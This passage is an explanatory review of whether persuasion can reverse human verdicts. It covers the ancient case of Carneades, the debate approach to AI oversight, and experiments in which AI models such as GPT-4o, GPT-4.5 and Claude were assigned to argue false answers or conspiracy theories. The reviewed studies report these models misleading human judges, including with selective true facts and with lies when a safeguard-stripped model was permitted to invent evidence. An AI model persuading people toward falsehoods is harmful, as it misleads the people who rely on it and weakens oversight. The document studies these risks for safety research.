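# Can skilled rhetoric reverse human verdicts toward the truth and away from it?

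## What does it mean to test an argument by whether a rebuttal reverses the verdict?

The reversal test is a rule for telling misleading arguments from sound ones when nobody can look up the right answer. A listener hears an argument and reaches a conclusion, then hears a critic's reply. If the reply persuades the listener of the opposite conclusion, the first argument counts as misleading. Like other methods of its kind, the test is meant to help people decide well when the experts, advocates or machines advising them know more than they do. Its main difficulty is an old problem from rhetoric, the study of persuasion. A good enough speaker may be able to persuade listeners whichever side is right, in which case a reversal reflects the speaker's skill and is weak evidence about the argument.

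### Carneades and Aristotle

The classic ancient case is Carneades (214–129/8 BC), head of the Academy, the school Plato founded in Athens. In 155 BC the Athenians sent him and other philosophers to Rome as envoys. According to Plutarch's *Life of Cato the Elder*, they went to get a judgment by the city of Sicyon undone, which had fined Athens five hundred talents. While there, the story goes, Carneades argued for justice one day and against it the next. The Christian writer Lactantius, in *The Divine Institutes*, says that Galba and Cato, the best orators of the day, were in the audience, and that Carneades gathered all the usual arguments for justice in the first speech so that he could overthrow them in the second.

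The evidence that Carneades spoke both for and against justice is thin. Mas (2020), in *La embajada del 155 a. C*, counts only three authors who say outright that he did: Lactantius, Cicero and Quintilian. Cicero, the earliest, wrote about a century after the embassy, and his *On the Republic* (1928 translation) is a dialogue in which a character called Philus presents the case against justice. Some of that speech survives only because Lactantius preserved it, so the two sources are hardly independent. Lactantius (about 250 to 325) wrote more than four centuries after the embassy and wanted to show that pagan philosophers could not defend justice because they did not know its origin. Quintilian, in *Institutio Oratoria* (1920 translation), hedges with "is said to have". Plutarch describes the crowds and the excitement but never mentions a pair of speeches on justice.

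J. G. F. Powell suspects that Cicero invented the lectures. Goh (2018), in *Scepticism at the Birth of Satire*, accepts that Powell may be right but thinks it more likely that people were telling the story soon after the envoys went home. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), scholars have doubted every part of the episode, including whether the lectures took place. There is better evidence that members of Plato's Academy in that period regularly argued both sides of a question, and many ancient authors say they did so to find the truth.

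Even if the whole story is true, it does not show that any listener changed sides. Lactantius reports that Carneades demolished his own argument, but not what Galba or Cato thought on either evening. The nearest thing to testimony from a listener is Cato's complaint to the Senate, as Plutarch gives it, that the envoys were men who "could easily secure anything they wished, so persuasive were they". Cato wanted the Senate to vote quickly and send them home. Carneades also composed the case that he went on to demolish, which is easier than demolishing the best case an opponent can build.

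Aristotle had taken a more hopeful view well over a century earlier. In the first book of his *Rhetoric* (quoted here from the English translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts), he wrote that, "generally speaking, that which is true and better is naturally always easier to prove". He blamed wrong court decisions on the advocates for the right side, who must have argued badly. He wanted orators to be able to prove either side of a case so that they would see the facts clearly and could answer people who argue unfairly, but he thought it wrong to persuade anyone of what is bad. He also conceded that some audiences cannot learn from even the best demonstration, and that a speaker has to work from what they already accept.

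So Aristotle gave truth an edge, which a large enough difference in skill could cancel. Mas reads Cicero's dialogue similarly. In his reading, Philus defends the bad thesis well, and Laelius, who answers him on behalf of justice, defends the good one badly. Cicero reversed Carneades' order and let the defender of justice speak second, which Mas explains by the advantage of speaking last. Aristotle's view and the legend of Carneades differ on a factual question, which is whether a speaker with the truth on his side wins more often against an equally skilled opponent, and by how much.

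### The test in symbols

The *judge* is the person who hears the arguments and decides, such as a juror, voter or reader. The *verdict* is the judge's choice between stated answers, so a judge whose confidence in an answer falls from 90% to 60% has not changed the verdict. A *reversal* is a change of verdict from one answer to the opposite one after a further argument. The *critic* is whoever supplies that further argument, and a *competent critic* has enough knowledge and skill to point out whatever is wrong with the first argument.

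Write x for an argument and V(x) for the verdict that the judge gives after hearing it. The critic then makes a reply, c, and V(x, c) is the verdict after both. On the reversal test:

x is misleading if V(x, c) ≠ V(x).

In a detective story, a will has been stolen from a locked study, and the thief is either Mrs Pell, the housekeeper, or Edwin, the nephew. The last chapter will reveal that Edwin did it. The judge is a reader halfway through the book. A friend argues that it must be Mrs Pell, because she keeps the only key to the study. This argument, x, convinces the reader, so V(x) is "Mrs Pell". A second friend gives a rebuttal, c, by pointing to a page the reader had skimmed, where the locksmith's order book lists a copy of the study key cut in Edwin's name three days before the theft. The reader changes the verdict, so V(x, c) is "Edwin", and the argument about the key counts as misleading.

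In this case the test gets it right without comparing either verdict with the truth revealed in the last chapter. It is attractive because it needs only two verdicts from one judge, one before the reply and one after. It can also catch an argument that contains few or no lies. Mrs Pell does keep the household's key, and the friend merely didn't mention the copy. The test is meant to catch what researchers call an *adversarial argument*, one that gets its verdict by exploiting a weakness in the judge (here, skimming) instead of supporting the answer.

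The rebuttal has to be competent for the test to work. If the second friend had also skimmed the page about the locksmith, he would have had nothing useful to say, the reader would have stuck with Mrs Pell, and a bad argument would have passed. The test also fails with a stubborn judge, because if no reply ever moves the reader, every argument passes, however bad.

### Why not just check the answer?

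A misleading argument can be defined more simply as one that leads the judge to a wrong answer. When there is an answer key, this definition works and the reversal test is unnecessary. But a jury usually can't look up the right answer, and neither can a minister deciding whether a treaty will hold.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) is about how people could supervise AI systems on tasks that exceed human ability, but its levels of difficulty apply to any adviser who knows more than the person taking the advice. At the first level, people can do the task themselves and show how. At the next, they cannot do it but can recognise a good result, as with a robot doing a backflip. Beyond that, they cannot judge the answer even with an explanation, because it may contain a flaw too subtle for them to see, and someone else has to point it out. That criticism may have a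 flaw of its own, which another speaker must point out, and so on.

The reversal test occupies the first step of that upper part: one argument, one criticism, and a judge who would not have found the flaw alone. Irving and colleagues have a formula for this step, borrowed from the theory of computational complexity. Let q be the question and H(q, x, y) the judge's decision after hearing an argument x and a reply y, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The side arguing for "yes" wins if

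∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

or in words, if there is some argument x such that the judge still decides yes whatever reply y the other side makes. An x of that kind would pass the reversal test against every possible critic.

They go on to prove that, with longer exchanges and perfect play on both sides, a judge of modest computing power can correctly settle a very large class of problems. The proof doesn't cover human judges, because it lets the mathematician choose the judge, H, to fit the problem, which makes any argument that survives every reply correct by construction. Human judges aren't chosen that way, and a housekeeper can look guilty to a reader for reasons that have nothing to do with who took the will. The three researchers present the mathematics as an analogy, and say it will take extensive testing to learn whether debate works with humans.

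### Debate and consultancy

There are two common ways of putting arguments before a judge, and they differ in whether anyone answers back.

In a *consultancy*, one arguer defends an assigned answer, right or wrong, and nobody opposes it. The judge may ask questions. If the assigned answer in the detective story is "Mrs Pell", the consultant makes the best case against her, and the reader hears no other. The result is V(x), the verdict on one side's argument. Assigning the wrong answer shows how easily a judge is misled when nobody argues the other side.

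In a *debate*, two arguers defend opposite answers before one judge. In the 2018 paper's version, both arguers see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge, who is told, for example, to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Only one side can win, so each has a reason to look for weak points in the other's statements.

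Everything then depends on the conjecture that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call their central claim. They add that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that, because lies lose, arguers who play to win will tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

One of their examples shows why anyone would expect this. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a limit a thousand binary digits long. Counting them all would take longer than the universe will last. The judge asks Alice for the total and for the number in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob, who knows the true figures, says which. Alice then splits that half, and Bob again picks a false part,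 until after about a thousand steps a single number is left, which the judge can check. Alice has to defend a false total wherever Bob challenges it, so he needs to find only one false part at each step. If her original total was true, Bob has no winning reply.

The example works because the exchange ends at something the judge can settle with certainty. Arguments about ordinary matters often have no such end. In another example from the same paper, Alice and Bob argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge sides with him. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the judge goes back to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, reversing the verdict again, to Bali.

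Someone who applied the reversal test after Alice's remark about the passport would have called Bob's case for Bali misleading, but one sentence later the case would have looked sound again. Under the test, the first reversal counts against the argument, whereas Irving and colleagues treat a reversal as a reason to keep going. Their exchange ends when one arguer no longer believes that any further statement could change the judge's mind, and resigns. It doesn't end when the judge feels sure, since the judge may have felt sure at several points along the way.

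The conjecture about lying only partly supports this test. If the conjecture is true, a competent critic will usually reverse a wrong verdict by refuting the false argument behind it. But the test also requires right verdicts to survive rebuttal. A false rebuttal of a sound argument is itself a lie, which by the conjecture a third speaker could refute, but the test ends with the critic's reply. The 2018 paper could not settle how people respond to such rebuttals, because the judge in its one experiment was an image classifier.

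### The objection

The same reader could hear the two sides in the opposite order. The first friend argues that Edwin did it because the locksmith's order book lists a copy of the key in his name. The reader agrees, and is right. The second friend, a skilled arguer, replies that Mrs Pell runs all the family's errands in the village and places orders in their names, so the entry shows whose account paid for the key, not who collected it. Everything in the reply is true, but the reader wrongly switches to Mrs Pell. Because the reply reversed the verdict, the first friend's argument counts as misleading under the test, although it is the soundest in the book. A reader who has not reached the last chapter cannot tell this case from the earlier one, because both consist of an argument, a reply and a change of mind.

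The objection to the reversal test is that a critic skilled enough to expose every bad argument may well be able to overturn good ones too. If she can overturn every verdict, then V(x, c) differs from V(x) for every x, and every argument counts as adversarial. How much this weakens the test depends on how often a competent critic can reverse human judges' right verdicts and how often she can reverse their wrong ones. If the two rates are equal, a reversal gives no information about the argument, though the arithmetic for unequal rates takes more care. The legend of Carneades suggests that both rates are high, and Aristotle's claim implies that wrong verdicts are easier to reverse than right ones.

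## Can the same persuader move people toward the truth and away from it?

Researchers can run a consultancy in which they randomly assign a skilled arguer to defend the true answer or the false one, then measure how often she overturns wrong verdicts and how often she overturns right ones. The *truth advantage* is how much more often she succeeds when her answer is true.

All the judges in the recent experiments are human, but the persuader is usually an AI model because researchers can have the same model argue either side to hundreds of people.

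### Shifts and verdicts

Most researchers who study persuasion ask people to rate how strongly they believe something from 0 to 100, before and after an argument, and report the average change. The reversal test uses verdicts instead, and the two methods can give completely different results.

Suppose thirty readers of the detective story rate how likely it is that Edwin stole the will. A rating above 50 counts as a verdict of "Edwin", and a rating below 50 as "Mrs Pell". All thirty lean toward Mrs Pell at first, some more firmly than others. A friend then argues that Edwin did it.

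| Group of ten readers | Ratings before | Ratings after | Average shift | Verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all at 30 | all at 44 | +14 | 0 |
| B | all at 30 | two at 100, eight still at 30 | +14 | 2 |
| C | all at 45 | all at 59 | +14 | 10 |

The average shift is 14 points in every group, but the number of reversed verdicts ranges from none to all ten. That number depends on how far people start from the middle of the scale and on whether everyone moves a little or a few people move a lot. A verdict can also reverse when a reader's view barely changes, as when she moves from 49 to 51.

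### People who start out unsure

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. People chose the Kennedy assassination, the 9/11 attacks and the origins of COVID-19, among others. They rated their belief from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then had a text conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In the first study, with 1,092 people, the researchers used a version of the model with its safeguards removed and told it that it could lie and invent evidence.

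Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points on average when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference small enough to be chance. A second study, with 814 people and the ordinary version of GPT-4o, found a rise of 11.9 and a fall of 12.9, again with no reliable difference. Despite its safeguards, the ordinary model argued for conspiracy theories as readily as the version stripped of them. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as slightly stronger than the arguments against it.

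Truth had no advantage in the average changes, but it did in the large ones. In the first study, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their conspiracy theory, compared with 8% when it argued for the theory. Small and moderate shifts were more common when it argued for the theory. Everyone had started between 25 and 75, so anyone who moved 40 points ended clearly on the persuader's side, below 35 or above 65. Costello and colleagues had not predicted this pattern. They think truth may have an advantage in lasting or consequential changes of belief, and say this needs testing.

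"True" and "false" are rough labels in this experiment, because the researchers used conspiracy theories to stand in for badly supported claims, and a few conspiracy theories turn out to be right. The model was better at lowering belief on some topics and at raising it on others. On 9/11, it lowered belief by 26 points and raised it by 19, while on election fraud it raised belief by about 14 points and lowered it by about 6, though the group for each topic was small.

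The model could argue for a conspiracy effectively without many lies. The researchers had a second AI model, connected to a search engine, score each factual claim for accuracy. Even in the most accurate quarter of the pro-conspiracy conversations in the first study, belief rose by 13.4 points. Someone replying to such an argument can't win by pointing to a lie and has to supply what it left out, as the second friend did with the locksmith's order book.

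Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, counted verdicts as well as shifts. They wrote 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, choosing ones that people tend to get wrong. One question was what happens to the water level in a swimming pool if a person in a floating canoe drops a rock from the canoe into the water. The level falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. In a trial run, 19% of students got this right.

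Participants answered all thirty questions and said how confident they were. Each then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, and the researchers assigned the adviser one of the two answers to argue for. On the fifth question the adviser always argued against the participant's original answer, so the adviser succeeded only if the participant reversed their verdict.

In the first of their four experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 advised 123 students. The fifth question was one on which the student had been especially unsure, with an average confidence of 21%. GPT-4.5 reversed 79% of these verdicts, compared with the 40% the researchers would have expected by chance from people so unsure. It succeeded 82% of the time when its answer was false and 76% when it was true, which is not a reliable difference. Although most students switched sides, about half were right before the conversation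 (51%) and about half were right after it (47%).

### Correcting a belief that an argument has just produced

One stage of the conspiracy experiments comes close to a real reversal test. After people had heard the case *for* a theory and rated their belief again, they had a second conversation, in which an AI model rebutted the false claims from the first. Belief fell by 17.7 points, ending 5.8 points lower than before the first conversation. (The rise and fall don't quite add up to the net change, presumably because the researchers estimated them separately.) In the second study, belief fell by 14.6 points and again ended below its starting level. If these falls moved enough people across the midpoint of the scale, the original arguments would count as misleading under the reversal test, which would be correct for most conspiracy theories.

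The critic in this experiment had help that critics rarely get. Before the second conversation, participants read on screen that the first AI might have given them false or misleading information, and they had to answer questions to show they understood. The second AI had the first AI's instructions and the full transcript of the first conversation, and was told to correct every false claim in detail. The fall in belief therefore mixes the effect of a good reply with the effect of learning from the researchers that the first speaker was unreliable, which a judge who needs the test would not already know.

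The experiment also tested reversal in only one direction. Nobody tried to restore the beliefs of people who had been argued out of a conspiracy theory, because the second conversation was a debriefing meant to repair the damage done by the first, and these people had no false beliefs to repair. This is a serious gap because both sides of the dispute would predict that the correction works, whether they think lies are easier to refute than to defend or think a good arguer can reverse anything. They disagree about what would happen if a new persuader tried to persuade people who had just given up their theory to believe it again. The same model could raise belief by 12 to 14 points among people who were unsure, so it might well have restored some of their belief, but this is a guess.

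### People who already have an answer

A quiz is a better place to look for reversals of right verdicts, because many people know some of the answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an online quiz in which people answered ten two-option questions and earned more for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to push the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker gave the answer they were pushing. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

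People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Human persuaders raised that by 7.8 percentage points when they argued for right answers and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for wrong ones. Claude raised it by 12.2 points and lowered it by 15.1. In a follow-up with partly different questions, people working alone scored 75.3%. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, raised that by 8.3 points and lowered it by 17.5.

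A persuader arguing for the truth had fewer answers to change, so those figures make falsehood look at least as effective as truth. In every thousand questions, people working alone would have got about 702 right and 298 wrong. When Claude argued for the truth, it corrected about 122 of the 298, or 41%. When it argued for falsehood, it changed about 151 of the 702 to wrong answers, or 22%. The last two columns below give the same calculation for each persuader.

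| Persuader | Right when alone | Right when the persuader argued for the truth | Right when the persuader argued for the falsehood | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 26% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 34% | 23% |

A wrong answer was therefore more likely to change than a right one, whoever did the persuading. These are net figures from comparing groups, so they don't show which individuals changed their minds. Claude still turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, because more answers were right to begin with. Liu and colleagues similarly say of their own results that the high starting score left less room to detect improvement than decline, which may partly explain why deception looked so effective.

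Jones and colleagues tested confident people in their third experiment, with 420 students. This time the fifth question was the one the student had been most confidently *right* about, with an average confidence of 95%, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. GPT-4.5 reversed 42% of the verdicts in conversation, compared with 17% for a one-line hint that only named the wrong answer.

On the 100-point scale, the conversations moved these students' confidence by 39 points on average, compared with 33 points for the unsure students in the first experiment, yet there were about half as many reversals. A student who starts out 21% confident needs only a small shift to switch answers, while a student who starts at 95% needs a shift of nearly the whole scale.

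The fourth experiment had both confident people and a fair comparison between truth and falsehood. Participants were about 90% confident, and half of them were wrong. The adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. Human advisers reversed 65% of the wrong verdicts and 33% of the right ones. GPT-5 reversed 78% of the wrong ones and 63% of the right ones, and the difference between its two rates just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

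When Jones and colleagues pooled the AI conversations from all four experiments, the AI's advantage when arguing for a true answer grew steadily with the judge's confidence. Among people who had been 50% confident, the AI was about as likely to succeed with a false answer as with a true one (the gap was about one percentage point). Among people who had been 90% confident, it was 17 points more likely to succeed with a true answer. Nearly all of this increase came from people who had initially been right. Their chance of giving in fell from 82% at 50% confidence to 60% at 90% confidence, while the chance for people who had been wrong fell only from 83% to 77%. The researchers ran this pooled analysis after seeing the separate results, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison in the fourth experiment. The two results agree.

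Their explanation is that people who are confident and right usually know something that a false argument has to contradict, while unsure people have nothing to check the argument against. Confidence alone was a poor guide to the truth on these questions, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. True arguments persuaded confident people who were wrong about as easily as they persuaded unsure people.

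### Learning whom to trust

A judge who can't evaluate an argument might still learn which advisers to believe. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, some advisers argued for the right answer on all of the first four questions, and others argued for the wrong answer on all four. The researchers told half of the participants the correct answer after each question.

Participants who saw the correct answers learned to be wary of advisers who had been wrong. On the fifth question, where every adviser argued for a wrong answer, advisers who had always been right until then reversed 67% of verdicts, and those who had always been wrong reversed 21%. Without feedback, an adviser's record made no reliable difference, with always-wrong advisers reversing 48% of verdicts and always-right ones 38%. In the second experiment, where the students were unsure of the fifth question and got no feedback,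 the figures were 89% and 90%.

The people who would use the reversal test get no feedback either, so they can't count on noticing that a speaker has been wrong four times running. The students without feedback in the third experiment did have some ability to tell true answers from false ones. In the conversations about the first four questions, when the adviser disagreed with them, they went along with true answers 81% of the time and false ones 48%. But resisting false claims didn't make them any warier of the adviser who had made them. Jones and colleagues suggest that a person may feel sure enough to keep her own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

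Liu and colleagues saw more learning than Jones did. Quiz takers' willingness to accept Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to accept its right answers barely changed. After quiz takers had held firmly to a right answer against Claude's arguments, they followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no difference. Money may explain some of the contrast with Jones, since the quiz takers earned more for being right and the students didn't.

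### Opinions with no right answer

There is no answer key for questions about justice, Carneades' subject in Rome, or for most policy questions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how far skilled persuaders can move people on such questions. British participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The persuaders were members of the public, professional canvassers, 56 elite debaters (four of them world champions) and AI models from several companies.

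Members of the public moved opinions by 4.7 points more than a neutral chat did, debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 14. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. The objection to the reversal test concerns persuaders like this, which can reverse nearly half of opposing verdicts in fifteen minutes. But the experiment can't show whether arguing for the truth gives a persuader an advantage, because no position counted as the true one. The debaters had also voted on which positions to use and chose the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, so their task was easier than having to win from either side.

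Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuaders who made the most factual claims moved opinions the most. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, it made about 12, and did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally correlated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people suspected their partner of making things up. These findings about accuracy are only correlations, because the researchers didn't vary it deliberately. Still, if people respond to how much they hear and can't tell which parts are true, truth would have very little advantage with an unsure judge, which is what Costello and Jones found.

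When the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the conspiracy and quiz experiments, and in Jones's, people gave their final answers within minutes of the conversation, so nobody knows how many of those reversed verdicts would have lasted.

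### Why the truth advantage comes and goes

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from the choice of judges. Costello and colleagues kept only people who were unsure, and Jones and colleagues started with questions on which the students were close to guessing. Both choices remove the knowledge a judge could use to catch a false argument, and in both cases the average truth advantage disappeared. The advantage returned when Jones and colleagues moved to people who were confident. Costello's participants also picked theories they half believed, and Jones's questions had wrong answers that look right, so in both experiments the judges found the false side plausible from the start.

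Conversation seems to matter too. In Jones's third experiment, students who got no feedback were more likely to accept a true answer than a false one after talking it over. This advantage disappeared when they got only a one-line hint: they followed 25% of the true hints that contradicted them and 32% of the false ones. So the true answers weren't just more believable at first sight, and something about having to defend an answer must have favoured them.

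The choice of measure explains some of the remaining differences. In the conspiracy study, the average shift was the same in both directions, but very large shifts were more often toward the truth. In the quiz, the points lost to persuasion toward falsehood matched or exceeded those gained from persuasion toward truth, but the share of wrong answers corrected was larger than the share of right answers reversed.

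The persuader's skill may also matter. In Jones's fourth experiment, the truth advantage was 32 percentage points for human advisers and 15 for GPT-5, but with so few participants that difference could be due to chance. In the quiz, human persuaders were about 2.4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to make a right one wrong, compared with 1.9 times for Claude and 1.4 times for DeepSeek. If that pattern is real, truth helps weaker persuaders more than stronger ones. Jones and colleagues warn that the truth advantage may shrink as AI models become more persuasive.

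Part of the human truth advantage may have come from discomfort with lying. The human advisers had answered the questions before they were assigned a side. When they had to argue against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the figures were 56% and 43%, a gap small enough to be chance. Advisers did worst when they had to defend an answer they knew was false. That weakness would do little to protect listeners from someone like Carneades, who had trained for years to argue either side.

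AI advisers had a milder form of the same problem. Jones and colleagues found that the models conceded in 8% of the conversations where they had to defend a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where they had to defend a true one. All the concessions came from GPT-4.5. On one question, about a sourdough starter that doubles every day, it conceded in more than half of the conversations where it had the false answer. When the researchers left out every conversation with a concession, the overall truth advantage became too small to distinguish from chance, but it was still linked to the judge's confidence.

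Some subjects also make it easier to mislead people with true statements. AI advisers arguing for a false answer to a physics or probability question almost never misled people with true statements alone. They made at least one false statement in 94% of conversations, which a judge who knew some physics could catch. When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, most of its claims were accurate, and it could rely on suggestive facts without their context. But it became much less persuasive in a third study, where the researchers told it to use only true claims.

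Jones and colleagues caution that in all such results with AI persuaders, an apparent advantage for truth could be an advantage for whatever answer the model already favours, since the true answer is usually also the one the model would give if asked. Their human advisers provided some evidence against this, doing at least as well defending the true answer on questions they had originally got wrong as on questions they had got right.

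## When both sides argue, which verdicts get reversed?

A consultant who defends a false answer can win by leaving something out, and the judge has to notice the omission without help. In a debate, an opponent who knows the subject can point it out, but she is just as free to attack a true answer. Debate might make judges more accurate, or it might only help whichever side argues better.

Researchers can separate the effect of the truth from the effect of the advocates. If two equally skilled arguers defend opposite answers and judges tend to choose the right one, the truth must be the cause. If cases are alike on average and only the advocates differ, any difference in the verdicts comes from the advocates. Several experiments have matched arguers by skill, and Philadelphia's murder courts happened to produce a comparison of different advocates on similar cases.

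### Stories the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one, which the researchers randomly assigned to the two debaters. Most of the 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, came from New York University's debate team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so debaters could quote selectively but not invent lines.

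After each round the judge said how likely each answer was and chose whether to hear more. Her score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability she finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times she asked for another round. A judge who said 50% and never asked for more would score −1. A judge who settled on 90% after two extra rounds would score about −0.25 if she was right and −3.4 if she was wrong, so overconfidence was expensive.

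Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a difference that is barely statistically significant. When the consultant was dishonest, they chose the wrong answer 40% of the time. Judges were also scored on the probabilities they gave. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, where judges would have scored better on average by always answering 50%.

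Michael and colleagues examined why judges had reached mistaken verdicts. In 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent can supply that evidence. The 24 mistaken debate verdicts had other causes. In 46% of them, the debater with the true answer had missed evidence she could have used, so the critic had not been fully competent. In a quarter, the judge had stopped after a single round. In two, the judge had changed sides and ended the debate at once, before anyone could answer the argument that had changed her mind. The reversal test never allows such an answer, because it stops at the critic's reply.

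Michael and colleagues also ran some sessions with OpenAI's GPT-4, which argued much worse than the students. It lied so poorly that judges did better when it defended a false answer as a consultant (87% right) than when it defended a true one (74%). Overall, judges were right in 78% of GPT-4's debates and 80% of its consultancies. With the students, accuracy was higher in debates and lower in consultancies, so skill seemed to help judges find the truth when the arguer had an opponent and to hinder them when there was none. The differences between human and AI arguers were small enough to be chance, though, and the researchers warn that there may be a strong dishonest strategy their debaters never found.

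In 2024, Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues reported a similar result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with AI models as debaters and questions from the same collection of stories. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% for judges who had only the question and the two answers. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive.

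Debating a hidden story gives the debater with the true answer a considerable advantage, however, because the answer is in the text, that debater can quote it, and the judge can trust the quotation. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average before reaching a verdict. In an earlier study by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, judges could skim the story for 90 seconds and debaters had only one or two turns, and the debates did not help.

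Hiding the story also removes prior opinions. In 91% of the debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%, so hardly any judge started with a correct verdict that could be reversed. These experiments show that an opponent can help an uninformed judge find the answer, but they can't show how often an opponent talks a judge out of a correct one.

### Judges who already have an opinion

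To measure reversals in both directions, researchers need judges who start with some right answers and some wrong ones. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found such judges by asking people about factual claims on COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after they read a debate between AI models, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among people with mainstream views about the pandemic, accuracy rose by 6.9 points after a debate and fell by 7.5 points after a consultancy. Rahman and colleagues also report that debates caused fewer harmful reversals than consultancies did.

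Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported reversals in each direction in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed answers from 507 people in five experiments on ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Each person first chose between two general statements, for example that engineers have or have not built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal.

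Each person then chose between two specific statements on the same subject and rated their confidence. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government had paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because supersonic passenger flight wasn't viable. Next, the person either read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or had a conversation with a single copy that defended one of the statements. Each debater wrote three speeches of up to 100 words, at the same time as its opponent. Afterwards the person chose again.

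Among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The head counts in this table are calculated from the percentages of people who switched in each direction, which the paper gives in an appendix. The people in the last two rows read a debate and answered again before discussing it, so their figures don't include any effect of the discussion.

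| What people did before answering again | People | Wrong at first | Of these, switched to right | Right at first | Of these, switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to a consultant | 80 | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |
| Read a debate | 92 | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
| Read a debate, with a group discussion to follow | 127 | 61 | 21 (34%) | 66 | 7 (11%) |
| Read a debate, with an AI discussion to follow | 105 | 52 | 18 (35%) | 53 | 14 (26%) |

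People gave up wrong answers about as often after a debate as after a consultancy, and if anything slightly less often. But they abandoned 44% of their right answers after talking to a consultant, compared with 11% after reading a debate in the first two debate groups. Here, the main benefit of having an opponent was to protect judges who were already right. The results from Rahman and colleagues fit this, since their mainstream judges became less accurate with a lone consultant and more accurate when somebody argued back.

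Right verdicts were less protected in the last of the three debate groups, where 26% turned wrong. It isn't clear why, because people in all three groups had done much the same thing up to that point. Only the first group's gain in accuracy remained statistically reliable after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Across the three groups, debates reversed 35% of wrong verdicts and 16% of right ones.

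The improvement looks real rather than a result of confusion. Judges started at 41%, so answering at random after a debate would have raised their accuracy to about 50%. But random answers would also have reversed about half of the right verdicts, and the debates reversed far fewer. Still, with 92 people, the final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

Most of the corrections in that group came from the 45 people whose general belief was wrong. Thirteen of them switched to the right specific answer and two switched away from it, but 25 still had the wrong answer at the end. Confidence was a poor guide to whether the conversation had helped. Average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 after a consultancy, where accuracy didn't improve, but only from 58 to 68 after a debate, where it did.

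### How hard was it to refute the false side?

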